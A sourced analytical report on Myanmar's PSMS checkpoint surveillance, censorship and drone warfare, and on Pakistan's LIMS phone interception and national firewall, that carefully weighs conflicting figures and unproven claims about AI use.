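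On 12 August 2026, airport police in Tachileik were checking passengers for a domestic flight when they found through PSMS that the township's police had listed a woman as a fugitive in 2024. They held her in the airport until soldiers came, a little after five o'clock, and drove her away. The witness in DVB's *တာချီလိတ်လေဆိပ်၌ PSMS စနစ်ဖြင့် အမျိုးသမီး ၁ ဦးကို စစ်တပ်က ဖမ်းဆီး* didn't know where they took her. The commander-in-chief names the home affairs minister, who controls the police, so PSMS is in effect a military system even when no soldier is present.

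### What the arrest figures count

The figure most often given for PSMS is 1,657 arrests between 7 March and 21 May 2025, about 22 a day. It comes from the authorities, and later accounts disagree about what it covers. Frontier Myanmar, citing Eleven Media, a news company that operates under the regime, says it counts only arrests by the Mandalay Region police. Burma News International also cites the Mandalay police, but gives about 1,650 arrests, for March and April only. DVB, citing a pro-military outlet, reports more than 1,600 arrests across all the areas the military holds. Human Rights Myanmar attributes the arrests to a nationwide system and says the 1,657 people's images matched the database.

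These are almost certainly versions of one announcement. Two newsrooms trace it to the Mandalay police, so it probably covers only one region, in which case the national total would be higher. Eleven Media's report included ordinary criminal suspects and alleged deserters from the army and police, so the figure isn't a count of dissidents. It is also unclear how many of the 1,657 the police would have caught with paper lists, or how many travellers they checked to find them.

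In March 2025, officers at checkpoints in Mawlamyine and Kalaw stopped two women and a man whom the database listed as wanted for "financing terrorism", a charge the junta uses against people who send money to the resistance. That May, officers arrested a university student in Nansang on the same charge. She hadn't known that she was put on the list three years earlier. Mizzima's *Myanmar junta deploys AI-powered Russian and Chinese tracking system* (2026) cites several more cases from the Spring Revolution Database, a group that collects evidence for war crimes trials. They include a CDM family detained in June 2025 and a 29-year-old woman arrested at Kalaw that December.

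The same group puts the watchlist at about 50,000 people, or roughly one citizen in a thousand. Fulcrum gives the same number, but the two may share a source. According to Human Rights Myanmar, officials also add political prisoners released under amnesties, who can then be stopped again at checkpoints.

Ma Wai, a protest leader from Mandalay, told Burma News International that many resistance members came into the cities to help after the March 2025 earthquake. Junior officers did not recognise them, she said, but checking their card numbers could now raise suspicion. Before PSMS, wanted people were in most danger near home, where the police knew them. Now that police share a list, officers across the country can arrest them without having heard of them before.

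### How much of this is AI?

Human Rights Myanmar describes PSMS as an AI system that can identify people from their faces alone and combine records about them in real time, but its own table lists such functions only as potential. ACLED's *State repression increases under the Myanmar military’s new leadership* (2026), which relies on very different evidence, says that the military uses PSMS to identify, track and arrest dissidents, and that AI-enabled cameras linked to identity and biometric databases have greatly expanded its ability to monitor the population.

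| Account | What it says about the technology | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Myanmar | AI, face recognition, real-time data fusion | Leaks, partner organisations, whistleblowers and news reports |
| ACLED, July 2026 | PSMS, plus AI-enabled cameras linked to databases | A general statement, with no example of an arrest that began with a camera |
| Mizzima, February 2026 | Face recognition and biometrics from Huawei, with a Russian application | The Spring Revolution Database's report on war crimes, which includes named arrests |
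| Fulcrum, early 2026 | Chinese AI cameras feed the watchlist, but the system isn't fully integrated and people still compile the lists by hand | Press investigations and an unnamed person in the local security industry |
| Frontier Myanmar, June 2025 | Officials look up personal details by hand | Unnamed sources; the article also quotes travellers, a driver and officials |
| DVB, November 2026 | Officials type details into Russian-made software | Yangon residents and people close to the administration and the army |

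People who have been through a check give similar accounts of an official taking their card, entering or scanning a number and reading the result. A young man from Mawlamyine said soldiers in Mon State did this on their own phones, according to Burma News International's *Mon State sees tighter enforcement of PSMS surveillance system*. The article also lists AI, face recognition, bank accounts and social media activity among the system's components, but its witnesses mention only identity numbers, cards and a soldier looking through a teacher's phone.

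Frontier's evidence has weaknesses too. Its police source hadn't yet used the tablet himself, and the article appeared only three months after the roadside checks began, so the military may have added functions since. Burma News International reports an upgrade from 22 October 2025 that let officials identify more suspects. In *Five Years After Coup, Myanmar's Digital Authoritarianism Enters New Phase* (2026), Wai Phyo Mint and Darika Bamrungchok, analysts at the digital rights group Access Now, mention reports of iris scans at roadside checkpoints but call the system's full impact "difficult to unpack and measure". In November 2026, however, DVB was still describing officials typing.

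The lookup of identity numbers is documented, but face matching at checkpoints is only a possibility. The photographs that officials take in Yangon homes could go into a face-matching system, but nobody has shown that they do. The arrest of someone carrying another person's genuine card would be good evidence of face matching, because looking up the card's number would not have identified him. No published case describes such an arrest. Most people on the list carry their own cards, so the lookup is enough to catch them with or without face matching.

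It is equally unclear who built PSMS. DVB and Khit Thit Media, another Burmese outlet, call it Russian, Burma News International's report from Mon State names Huawei, and the Spring Revolution Database names both Russia and Huawei. Frontier Myanmar couldn't confirm any of this, and the junta has not commented on the technology. The English name also varies, and some reports use "People Surveillance and Management System". A Russian lookup program could well run alongside Chinese biometric equipment, but none of these reports cites a contract that would settle the question. The ministry's own staff could also have written PSMS, since a program that checks a number against a list is simple.

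### Cameras in the cities

The street cameras are separate from PSMS, though the military may have connected the two. The elected government began Myanmar's Safe City projects before the coup, and the junta expanded them. Yangon had around 3,000 cameras at 1,000 locations before 2021, according to Fulcrum, which names Huawei, Hikvision and Dahua as the suppliers. Human Rights Myanmar reports that there are also cameras in Naypyidaw and Mandalay, and plans to install them in all 14 states and regions. Two weeks after the coup, the junta suspended the parts of the privacy law that protected people against surveillance and searches without a warrant.

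Both accounts say the cameras can recognise faces and number plates. Human Rights Myanmar bases this mainly on reports from 2021 and 2022, which are reasonable evidence of what the authorities installed but not of how they use it today. Fulcrum says the authorities have arrested protesters after matching faces from camera footage, but it doesn't describe a case. The claim is quite plausible, because officers can search recorded protest footage at their own pace, which is easier than picking a wanted person out of a moving crowd.

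False alarms probably wouldn't stop the military from scanning crowds either. If they grow with the length of the watchlist, as they do in NIST's tests, a list of 50,000 names would produce about 12 false alarms per million faces. The registry's photographs may be a bigger obstacle. Many of its records come from old paper forms, and the software has little to match against when a photograph is outdated or missing.

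### Blocked sites and arrests for posts

The firewall affects far more people than the checkpoints. Human Rights Myanmar analysed 198,000 tests from January 2025 to January 2026, each an attempt to open a website through a particular phone or internet company. Before the election campaign, 79 per cent of tests on the largest independent news sites failed. The failure rate rose to 93 per cent during the three months before the vote and fell to 85 per cent afterwards.

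Users seldom see a notice that the authorities have blocked a site. In 98 per cent of cases the connection breaks, as it might on a bad network. Ordinary faults can't explain many of these failures, because Eleven Media's site failed in at most 1 per cent of tests. The organisation slightly overstates its results by describing them as the share of the public's attempts that the military obstructed. The tests measure how thoroughly each company blocks a site, but not how many readers gave up or got through with a VPN.

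During the campaign, Facebook failed in 98 per cent of tests, and the encrypted messengers Signal and WhatsApp failed about as often. Telegram failed in only 5 per cent and TikTok in 12 per cent. Human Rights Myanmar thinks the military is pushing people towards apps that it can monitor more easily, since neither Telegram nor TikTok encrypts messages end to end by default. It also offers a simpler explanation, that the two companies have done less than Facebook to exclude the military's own accounts.

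The censors blocked VPNs and similar tools less completely. These tools failed in 65 per cent of tests on average during the campaign, although Proton VPN, a popular one, failed in 93 per cent. People keep installing new VPNs as the censors block the old ones. The authorities also check phones for these apps by hand, and since May 2024 they have arrested or fined people who have one, according to Human Rights Myanmar.

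The Cybersecurity Law of January 2025 requires internet companies and online platforms to keep users' names, IP addresses, browsing logs and locations for at least three years, and to hand them over without a court order. The 1,657 arrests that Fulcrum connects with this law ended in May 2025, but by Human Rights Myanmar's account the law took effect only in July. The military didn't need the new law, because rules it added to the Counter-Terrorism Law in 2023 already allowed real-time interception.

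Estimates of how many people the military has detained for what they post online differ widely. ACLED, using the military's own data, gives more than 20,000 between 2024 and May 2026, or almost 700 a month. The research group Data for Myanmar, in *1,993 people were detained for criticizing the Myanmar military* (2025), gives a far lower total for a longer period, from February 2022 to October 2025. Its count had reached 1,480 by the end of January 2024, according to Radio Free Asia's *1,500 arrested in Myanmar since 2022 in social media crackdown*, so it rose by about 24 a month after that.

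Much of the gap must exist because Data for Myanmar counts cases that appear in pro-junta newspapers and other media, which don't report every arrest. But the military's number is also hard to reconcile with the roughly 30,000 political arrests of all kinds that the Assistance Association for Political Prisoners counted in the five years after the coup. The military may be including brief detentions or non-political offences. It also has a reason to exaggerate if it wants people to be afraid of posting. The 20,000 figure is therefore best read as the military's claim.

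Much of the online monitoring relies on people reading posts. Human Rights Myanmar reports that supporters of the military look for critics on social media and publish their names, addresses and family details, often on Telegram, and that raids sometimes follow. In July 2026 the Thai news site Prachatai reported that the government had set up a committee to watch online activity around the clock for false news and political attacks. Software could do part of that work, but these accounts don't document its use.

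### Finding conscripts

The military began enforcing a conscription law in February 2024, after heavy battlefield losses. DVB (2026) estimates that it conscripted 96,000 men in the first 20 intakes. The home inspections in Yangon become stricter as each new intake approaches. People close to the local administration told DVB that superiors had ordered officials to use PSMS to identify CDM members, people with links to the resistance, wanted people and those liable for conscription. Someone close to the military described conscription as a convenient excuse, because soldiers searching a house for recruits can also arrest opponents there.

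Human Rights Myanmar also lists a separate conscription database, the National Service Information Management System, but the army still seizes people almost at random. In Burma News International's *Myanmar Junta Escalates Arbitrary Arrests in Yangon Ahead of New Conscription Cycle* (2026), Yangon residents described soldiers taking pedestrians off the street and commuters out of railway stations. One couple saw a group bundle a young man into an unmarked van. Local officials have also demanded two men from each ward and collected fees from families who want to protect their sons.

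The military has to do this because its register is poor. Many of the men on file have probably moved, gone abroad or paid an official to leave them alone. The records seem more useful for checking people soldiers have already stopped than for finding them.

### Getting past the checks

The officials who run the system also sell ways around it. A CDM teacher in Yangon paid a broker 70,000 kyats, about 16 US dollars, to have someone look him up in the database before he travelled. "There wasn't any remark saying I had joined the CDM," he told Frontier Myanmar. Brokers can offer this only because they have contacts among the authorities, so the watchlist is not very secret. It is also incomplete, since the teacher had joined the movement. A clean result isn't a guarantee, because someone can add a name the next day.

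Others pay at the checkpoint. A driver told Burma News International that soldiers near Mawlamyine nearly arrested a teacher after looking through her phone, and that she paid them to let her go. The database has also created new opportunities for bribery. A man who had lost his identity card couldn't replace it because staff found no number in the computer for his grandfather, who died in 1956. He got his new card after paying an immigration officer 250,000 kyats, according to Frontier Myanmar.

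People without money or contacts avoid the roads. This is difficult because the tablets move between checkpoints and drivers can't always warn their passengers. A security expert from an underground group told Frontier Myanmar that openly refusing to give data may attract closer surveillance, though he advised people to avoid the collection where they could.

The government's plans would remove some of these gaps. Liang (2026) reports in *Myanmar's digital ID strategy comes amid a fraught landscape* that the government is merging the old registration cards into a digital identity system based on the UID, with smart cards and identification by mobile phone, under a plan that runs to 2030. Officials make fewer mistakes when they scan a card than when they type in its details, and a card tied to a fingerprint or face is harder for someone else to use. The new system won't do much about bribery,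 since the same officials would run it.

The plan also depends on holding territory. Officials could hold the 2024 census in only 145 of Myanmar's 330 townships and missed about 20 million people, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: Myanmar* (2026). The military can't run a checkpoint in a town it doesn't hold, so its opponents are safest from PSMS in resistance areas, where the military's aircraft and drones are the greater danger. When it retakes a town, the checks resume. In Falam, in Chin State, soldiers put up a checkpoint at a main junction on 6 August 2026, soon after regaining full control. They questioned young and middle-aged residents and briefly detained three men, including a driver for the Baptist church, according to Burma News International's *Myanmar Junta Increases Arbitrary Detentions and Security Checks in Chin State* (2026).

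## Did drones help Myanmar's military recover lost territory?

Drones helped Myanmar's military retake towns in 2025 and 2026, but Chinese pressure on the armed groups probably did more. The effect of drones is also hard to separate from that of the jets, artillery and conscripts the military used with them. Arnold's *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight* (2026), a study for the London School of Economics, gives the fullest account of how both sides came to rely on drones and covers the war to mid-2025.

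### The resistance goes first

The armed groups that formed after the 2021 coup, mostly known as People's Defence Forces (PDFs), had very few guns. They started with homemade bombs, and within months they were dropping explosives from drones. ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025) dates the first reported drone attack to December 2021, in Sagaing Region. People in Myanmar already had experience with Chinese agricultural drones, most with six rotors, that could carry a mortar round. Fighters bought other models online and brought them over the Thai and Chinese borders. Videos of the attacks helped raise money and encouraged other groups to make their own.

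The military had jets and helicopters that its opponents could rarely shoot down, so it saw little need for cheap drones. It kept a few Chinese military models, mainly for surveillance.

That changed with Operation 1027, named after its start date, 27 October 2023. Three ethnic armies, the Ta'ang National Liberation Army (TNLA), the Myanmar National Democratic Alliance Army (MNDAA) and the Arakan Army, attacked military bases across northern Shan State, near the Chinese border. They had spent months buying drones in bulk from Chinese shops, and PDF fighters with experience of drone attacks joined them. Drones bombed a base first, which wore down the garrison and made it hard to counterattack. Infantry then surrounded the base and overran it. Arnold thinks the attackers dropped more than 20,000 bombs over the operation's two phases, which lasted into mid-2024. A soldier who retreated from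 one battle told ACLED that bombs fell "one batch after another like rain".

The alliance overran around 180 bases within a few weeks, according to the BBC's *Myanmar's army is taking back territory with relentless air strikes*. Drones were only part of the reason, as its three armies also had heavy artillery and a long history of working together. China could have stopped them but chose not to, almost certainly because it was angry about online scam centres run by clans allied to the junta.

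Other groups then launched their own offensives, and in the first eight months of 2024 the resistance took nearly a hundred towns. By the end of that year, the military had stable control of only 21 per cent of the country's territory and the resistance held more than 40 per cent, according to a December 2024 BBC investigation cited by Arnold. The military still held the largest cities, so its share of the population was probably much higher.

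### The military copies its opponents

In mid-2024 the military bought a first batch of 2,000 to 3,000 agricultural drones from China and converted them for combat. That July it created a Directorate of Drone Warfare in the capital, Naypyidaw, to train crews and develop tactics. An army general runs the directorate, which fits the aim of giving drones to ordinary field units. According to Arnold, China helps mainly with buying, training and production, while Russia supplies more aircraft and operational expertise.

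Min Aung Hlaing, then commander-in-chief, visited a drone maker in Chongqing, China, in November 2024, and military sources said supplies rose afterwards, according to AFP's *Myanmar military adopts anti-junta fighters' drone tactics* (2025). The military also copied designs. In October 2024 it attacked a Karen headquarters near the Thai border with exploding drones built much like those the resistance had been making for years. However, ACLED notes that both sides may have got their plans from the same outside source.

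The military also bought better Russian and Chinese jammers. When a jammer cuts a drone's radio link, the drone may crash, fly home or hover until its battery runs out. By 2025 nearly all the military's major bases had jammers that covered four frequency channels at ranges of up to 1,000 metres. Most resistance drones could use only three channels, so switching channels didn't help. One small group in Sagaing lost seven drones to jamming and went back to fighting on the ground.

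### Why the advantage changed sides

Cheap drones let the resistance attack from the air without an air force, and they helped the military aim its existing air power more accurately. A rebel drone that finds a bunker can drop a small bomb on it, while a military drone can pass the location to an artillery battery or a jet carrying 500-pound bombs. Reuters' *Human‑wave attacks and drones* (2025) found that lower-ranking commanders can now request air support directly, without the senior approval they used to need. This makes drone surveillance more useful because the target has less time to move.

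The military can also buy drones openly, while its opponents have to smuggle them. In November 2024, after a request from the junta's home affairs ministry, China began restricting drones and components crossing its border to resistance groups. The price of an agricultural drone rose from about 3,000 US dollars in 2023 to about 6,250 by 2025, although ACLED also blames inflation and the fall of the kyat. In DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare*, one interviewee says that China may have slowed the groups' purchases but certainly didn't stop them.

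Capturing towns made the resistance more vulnerable. Guerrillas who attack and disappear are hard to hit from the air, but fighters defending a town have to stay in known positions, short of ammunition, while drones watch them. Arnold also thinks the resistance became complacent. Jammers can't stop drones steered through an optical cable. These drones were changing the war in Ukraine by late 2024, but Myanmar's resistance groups didn't adopt them even in 2025.

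A well-equipped armed group can still use the military's own methods against it. In September 2026 the Arakan Army used electronic warfare to bring down drones around a besieged air defence base in Magway Region, according to local military sources cited in Burma News International's *Arakan Army Uses Electronic Warfare to Neutralize Junta Drones in Magway Region*. They included strike drones and eight-rotor drones carrying food and ammunition to the trapped garrison.

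### What the counts can show

By mid-2025, ACLED had recorded more than 2,100 drone strike events by resistance groups since December 2021, at over 600 locations. It had recorded more than 570 by the military, at 340 or more locations. ACLED counts multiple drone strikes on the same place on the same day as one event, and it records a drone strike during a ground battle only as a battle.

These rules make the figures a poor guide to whether drones win territory, because most of the bombs dropped in an assault on a base would be counted only as part of a battle. The figures do show how often each side attacked with drones outside battles. According to DW, the resistance was responsible for more than 130 such events in January 2024, and the military for five or six. In February 2025 the military was ahead for the first time, with nearly 50.

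Resistance drone strikes began to fall in early 2024, so China's border restrictions that November can't have started the decline. Jammers probably explain more of the decline than the restrictions do. Some of it may also reflect how strikes were counted, since the resistance spent much of 2024 fighting for towns, and drone strikes in those fights would have been counted as battles.

Myanmar Peace Monitor's *Junta Drone Strikes Continue to Rise Across Myanmar* (2026) recorded 55 drone strike events between 1 January and 25 February 2026 and attributed 40 to the military and 12 to PDFs. This monthly rate is lower than the one ACLED recorded a year earlier, but the two groups collect their data separately, so the difference doesn't show that the military was using fewer drones.

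### Drones against the other causes

The military was also short of soldiers. Reuters reported in December 2025 that conscription had brought in 70,000 to 80,000 recruits, and cited an estimated total force of 134,000. If that estimate includes the conscripts, they could be more than half of the army. Two rebel fighters said that in October 2025 the military struck Pazun Myaung, a village in central Myanmar, with artillery and drones for a week, then sent in wave after wave of infantry. One said some soldiers seemed to be advancing at gunpoint. Rebels said that earlier in the war, junta troops had usually fled once their losses mounted. More experienced officers and longer rests between deployments may also have helped the military.

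Conscripts are often unreliable. A group of army defectors, cited by the Council on Foreign Relations, counted more than 2,000 soldiers, police and conscripts who defected, surrendered or were captured between January and September 2025. But the military was calling up about 5,000 men in each intake, so it still grew despite these losses.

Air strikes increased more than anything else. ACLED recorded 197 between January and May 2023, 640 in the same months of 2024 and 1,134 in 2025. The 2025 figure is about twice the number of military drone strike events in the whole war up to then. Drones now guide many of these air strikes, and ACLED's analyst Su Mon, drawing on media reports and interviews with fighters, credits them with making the strikes more precise. But Dave Eubank of the Free Burma Rangers, an aid group that works in the war zones, told AFP that bombs fell 500 to 1,000 metres off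 target in 2021 and within 10 to 20 metres by 2023. If he is right, the drones the military bought in 2024 can't explain that improvement.

China's pressure gave the military territory it hadn't been able to take by force. China brokered a ceasefire with the MNDAA, whose troops left Lashio in April 2025 and escorted the junta's soldiers into the town. Lashio had been the headquarters of a regional military command and was the resistance's biggest gain. China also pushed the United Wa State Army, the best-armed group on the border, to stop supplying weapons to other armed groups. The TNLA accepted a ceasefire that October, and one of its senior officials said it had run out of ammunition and money.

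| Place | How the military regained it | What drones contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Lashio, April 2025 | The MNDAA withdrew under a Chinese-brokered ceasefire | Nothing directly |
| Nawnghkio, July 2025 | The TNLA retreated | Drone attacks had helped the military retake nearby villages |
| Kyaukme, October 2025 | Three weeks of fighting, after daily air strikes | Hit positions outside the town, alongside artillery |
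| Mogok and Momeik, October 2025 | The TNLA agreed to give them up under a ceasefire | Nothing directly, though earlier attacks had weakened the TNLA |
| Lay Kay Kaw, 2025 | The Karen National Union lost it in fighting | The Karen blame drones, conscripts and betrayal by allied militias |

The details for Lashio, Nawnghkio, Mogok and Momeik come mostly from ACLED's *Ahead of elections, Myanmar’s military capitalizes on foreign support*, and those for Kyaukme and Lay Kay Kaw from the BBC. The BBC judges that the junta retook the towns on the road to China mainly because China backed it. A rebel fighter near Mogok told Reuters that his side was losing ground "ultimately due to pressure from China".

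Arnold gives drones a bigger role. He attributes the 2025 offensives to the military putting drones in units across the army and learning to combine infantry, artillery and aircraft. Resistance groups told Su Mon that almost constant drone attacks had killed many of their fighters and forced them to retreat. Drones may also have made the ceasefires easier to get, since a resistance group that is losing fighters every day has more reason to give in to China.

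Both accounts could be right about different places. The MNDAA would probably still hold Lashio without Chinese pressure, however many drones the military had. The military might have retaken Kyaukme even without drones, because it had jets and more soldiers and its enemy was short of ammunition, but it would probably have needed more than three weeks. The clearest case for drones is Bhamo, a town in Kachin State that the military was trying to keep. Resistance forces attacked in December 2024 and quickly took the airport, but then struggled to advance against drones with thermal and night vision cameras. Radio Free Asia's *Myanmar's junta seeks to regain air edge with foreign night vision drones* (2025) describes footage of these drone attacks on pro-junta channels.

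In April 2025, the resistance captured the military's last base at Falam, in Chin State. Jets bombed the attackers continuously and the military kept its jammers on, so the resistance took the base with small arms. About a year later, troops stormed the town and took it back, according to Myers (2026) in *Misreading Myanmar's War*. Myers attributes the resistance's setbacks to its divisions, its shortage of arms and Chinese intervention, and mentions conscription and better drones as further reasons for the military's recovery.

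### How much of this is AI?

Very little of the drone war involves AI. A converted agricultural drone carries a bomb wherever its operator sends it. Thermal cameras let operators see people in the dark, but operators still have to recognise what is on the screen. ACLED lists 19 drone models available to the military. It describes one Chinese strike drone, the FLH7, as having a night vision camera and first-person view (FPV), which shows the pilot what the drone sees.

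The military is still adding drones of this kind. Karen News' *Myanmar Junta Deploys FPV Suicide Drones South of Myawaddy Following Frontline Losses* (2026) reports that, according to resistance officials, the military began using them near the Thai border on 7 November 2026. It had lost many infantrymen there, and Thailand had complained about stray shells landing in its territory. A pilot can steer an FPV drone more precisely than a gunner can aim a shell, so the military could keep attacking with less risk of hitting Thailand.

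The only published hint of automatic targeting is a sentence in ACLED's 2025 report, which says the military's exploding drones hover, "identify targets, and then launch their own attacks". This could mean that software picks the target, but it could equally describe a pilot watching the video and choosing when to dive. The sentence doesn't document automatic targeting, because ACLED names no software or processor and is contrasting these drones with others that only find targets for artillery and aircraft. Arnold mentions prototypes that resemble Iran's Shahed drones, which don't need AI to hit fixed coordinates. He mentions AI only when discussing cameras and surveillance in the cities.

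Autonomous killing by the military's drones therefore remains a forecast. The military has a reason to want drones that can finish an attack without a radio link, because the Arakan Army has shown it can bring down military drones by electronic means. But cable-guided drones would also avoid jamming, and they do not need AI. Arnold expects the resistance to adopt them, which could make the military's jammers much less useful.

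### The harm to civilians

ACLED's 2025 report counts at least 191 people killed in the military's drone strikes, of whom at least 158 were civilians. The civilian share of all drone deaths is probably lower than this 83 per cent, because ACLED leaves out strikes during battles, where fighters would make up a larger share of the dead. The count still shows that the military often uses drones where there is no battle. Myanmar Peace Monitor says that 26 of the military's 40 drone strike events in early 2026 targeted civilians, including schools, hospitals and camps for displaced people. The strikes killed 11 civilians and wounded 24. In one attack on 15 February, an exploding drone killed a woman and a two-year-old child in a village in Rakhine State.

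Greater accuracy hasn't protected civilians, because the military often targets them. Arnold cites an estimate by the research group Action on Armed Violence that drones carry out about a third of aerial attacks on civilians, though aeroplanes cause the most deaths. The military also drops bombs from paramotors, powered paragliders that carry up to three soldiers. ACLED recorded more than 120 uses of paramotors between December 2024 and mid-2025, with at least 70 deaths.

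The bombing continued in late November 2026. Radio Free Asia reported on 30 November that 46 air attacks had killed 89 civilians in nine days. The targets that month included a wedding, schools and residential areas, according to *Myanmar junta launches wave of deadly airstrikes a week after genocide ruling* (Khin Yi Yi Zaw and Phadu Tun Aung, 2026).

### The war in late 2026

By July 2026 the military had recaptured about 27 towns, along with the roads from Mandalay to Lashio and from Myawaddy to Kawkareik, according to ACLED's *Myanmar outlook* (2026). The resistance had taken nearly a hundred towns in eight months of 2024, so it probably still holds most of its gains. The number of recaptured towns doesn't show how much the BBC's figure of 21 per cent has changed, because the military can retake a town without retaking the countryside around it.

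Burma News International's *Myanmar Junta Struggles to Establish Control in Chin State* reports that the military has retaken several towns in the state but administers very little, and that resistance groups hold most of the territory. The article's source is the Chinland Council, a resistance body with an interest in understating the military's control, but ACLED also found that the military had yet to fully restore its administration in the areas it had regained. Drones are less useful for governing territory than for fighting over a town. They can find and kill people, but soldiers and officials have to be present to collect taxes or guard a road.

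The resistance has mostly given up large joint offensives and gone back to guerrilla warfare, which makes its fighters harder to find from the air. It can still attack far behind the front. On 10 September 2026 six exploding drones flew at Mandalay's airport, which shares its site with a military air base. State television said security forces had intercepted all six and that no aircraft or runway was damaged (Xinhua, *Airport in Myanmar's Mandalay attacked by drones*, 2026). The main resistance group said its fighters had attacked the air base and forced the airport to close (Rising, *Myanmar resistance group says it hit a military air base*, 2026). A security source confirmed that the airport would stay shut for two days (The Straits Times, *Myanmar airport shut after rebel drone attack*, 2026).

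Resistance raids on air bases have never been frequent enough to ground the military's jets. An attack on an air base at Meiktila in November 2024 damaged two aircraft, but the resistance spent nearly a year planning it and lost a dozen drones, including those lost in trials. ACLED expects the heaviest fighting to move to Sagaing, Magway and Mandalay, where the military can send troops freed by ceasefires elsewhere, and thinks a decisive victory is unlikely in the near term. Many young people are leaving the country to avoid conscription, and the military still depends on imported fuel and weapons.

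## What can Pakistan's army monitor, block and strike?

Pakistan's army and the ISI can listen to calls and read text messages through equipment that phone companies must buy and install for them. Civilian bodies do most of the website blocking and street surveillance. The telecoms regulator, the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority (PTA), runs the national firewall, and police run the cameras. But the army has more influence over these bodies than their legal status suggests. In 2023 a retired major general became head of the PTA, and a serving lieutenant general took charge of NADRA, which keeps the national identity register.

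### How LIMS taps a phone

In June 2024 the phone companies had to explain LIMS to a judge, and *The Politics of Exposure* (Qazi, 2025) describes what they told him. The PTA requires the system as a condition of their licences. Each company pays for the equipment, imports it and installs it at a site the PTA chooses. An officer from a "designated agency" then enters a phone number, or the serial number of a SIM card or handset, and the rest is automatic. One server sends the customer's texts and call records to a monitoring centre. Another sends the content of whatever else passes through the company's network, including audio and video, and the centre stores it.

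The companies said they can't tell which or how many customers the agencies are watching. Agencies can also ask the companies directly for records, and a 2016 PTA procedure obliges the companies to give call records to designated officers of the police, the ISI and the Intelligence Bureau (IB), the main civilian intelligence service. Amnesty International's *Shadows of Control* (2025) quotes people in the industry as saying "we cannot refuse requests for information if they come from the military".

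The companies didn't tell the court which agencies use LIMS, but Amnesty International names the armed forces and the ISI. In Gilgit-Baltistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir, the army hardly needs a private company's help, because its own Special Communications Organization dominates the phone market, with about 1.9 million subscribers.

LIMS also copies WhatsApp traffic but can't decrypt it. The companies said an agency could ask the app's owner to decrypt it, but WhatsApp doesn't hold the keys to its users' messages. Officers at the monitoring centre can see who called whom and when, which websites a person visited, where their phone was, and whether they may have used WhatsApp or a VPN, according to Asia News Network's *Pakistani authorities allegedly spying on millions through mass surveillance systems* (2025).

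This is ordinary database work, and AI analysis of the calls is only a possibility. The best-known use of machine learning on Pakistani phone records is SKYNET, a US National Security Agency program. Leaked agency documents describe how it scored phone users by their calls and movements to find al-Qaeda's couriers. It gave one of its highest scores to Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera bureau chief whose job involved meeting militants. Qazi writes that SKYNET identified thousands of people whom drones later killed, but the headline of the article she cites says only that it "may be" killing thousands of innocent people.

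### What the large numbers count

News reports on LIMS and WMS 2.0 use several very large numbers, none of which is a count of people under surveillance.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Over 4 million | Phone lines that LIMS could tap at the same time |
| 2 million | Internet sessions that the firewall could block at the same time |
| 650,000 | Web addresses on the firewall's list in December 2023 |
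| 1.4 million | Web addresses that the PTA has blocked since a 2016 law on electronic crime |

The first figure comes from a rule that each company must make it possible to monitor up to 2 per cent of its customers. Aaj English TV's *Audio leaks case* (2024) quotes the court order, in which the judge roughly estimated this as "over 4 million citizens". He started from about 192 million mobile and 2.5 million fixed-line subscriptions, 2 per cent of which is 3.9 million. Adding the 136 million broadband subscriptions would give 6.6 million, but would count many customers twice. Many Pakistanis also have more than one SIM card, so 4 million lines belong to fewer than 4 million people.

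Probably no one listens to that many lines. If each line carried ten minutes of calls a day, listening to every call would take about 83,000 people working eight-hour shifts. In 2015 the ISI and the IB told the Supreme Court that they were tapping thousands of phones, which is probably closer to the number they could listen to. But the monitoring centre stores what it receives, so officers can record far more than they listen to and search it later.

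Arab News' *Amnesty says Pakistan spying on millions through phone-tapping, firewall* (2025), a Reuters report, gives the figure of 2 million sessions. A session is one connection between a device and a site or app, and a phone may have dozens open. At 20 sessions each, 100,000 phones would reach the 2 million limit. The same report says Pakistan is "currently" blocking 650,000 links, but that number comes from a leaked work document dated 8 December 2023, almost two years before the report.

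### The firewall

According to that document, WMS 2.0 was at the time located at an international gateway in Karachi, two telephone exchanges, and a station where an undersea cable comes ashore. Most of Pakistan's foreign internet traffic passes through a few such places, so a firewall at those few can affect nearly everyone. The newspaper Dawn reported in September 2025 that the system covered all telecom providers.

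The leaked files show that the PTA operates the firewall. They don't show army officers using it, although the army could presumably get a site blocked by asking. Amnesty International says the operator can, with the help of NADRA's records, see who visited a website and from which phone and SIM card. Pakistanis have to give a fingerprint to register a SIM card, which makes it easy to combine data in this way.

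Other functions are less certain. The firewall can read unencrypted e-mail and could insert spyware into unencrypted web pages, but nobody has published a case of the PTA inserting spyware. According to Amnesty's report, as quoted in Dawn, the products "might be storing" e-mail content and browsing records.

An earlier firewall, which Amnesty International calls WMS 1.0, was meant to search the web for keywords and block "immoral" pages, but the technology wasn't good enough and the firewall mostly did ordinary blocking. The PTA has said that it stopped using deep packet inspection services in mid-2023. That may be true of the old system, but its Chinese replacement arrived the same year.

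The government issued no public tender for WMS 2.0. According to press reports, about 5 billion rupees (18 million US dollars) for the system came from a fund meant for research. A cabinet committee approved another 10 billion rupees for the wider programme in February 2024. When Pakistanis complained of slow internet that summer, ministers described the firewall as a cybersecurity measure and blamed the slowdown partly on people using VPNs.

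### How a leaked call exposed LIMS

From 2022, anonymous social media accounts published recordings of private conversations among Pakistan's political elite. In one, Imran Khan's wife, Bushra Bibi, seemed to talk to Zulfi Bukhari, a former aide to Khan, about selling watches. In another, the son of a former chief justice seemed to discuss payment for a place as an election candidate. Bushra Bibi and the former chief justice's son both went to the Islamabad High Court in 2023, arguing that such recordings were illegal, and Justice Babar Sattar heard the cases together.

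Sattar asked who could record phone calls, but the state's answers did not identify anyone. The attorney general said that the government had not permitted any intelligence agency to tap calls, according to Asia News Network (2023). The ISI said it could not find out who had posted the recordings. The IB would neither confirm nor deny that it tapped phones. The PTA conceded that companies had to maintain LIMS but said the system was not in use because the government had given no instructions to use it, and its chairman said that 90 per cent of phones had a virus anyway.

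In March 2024 Sattar and five other judges of the court complained in a letter that intelligence agencies were interfering in their work. Two days later the PTA, the IB and two other agencies asked him to withdraw from the case because he had signed the letter. He refused and fined the officials who had authorised the requests.

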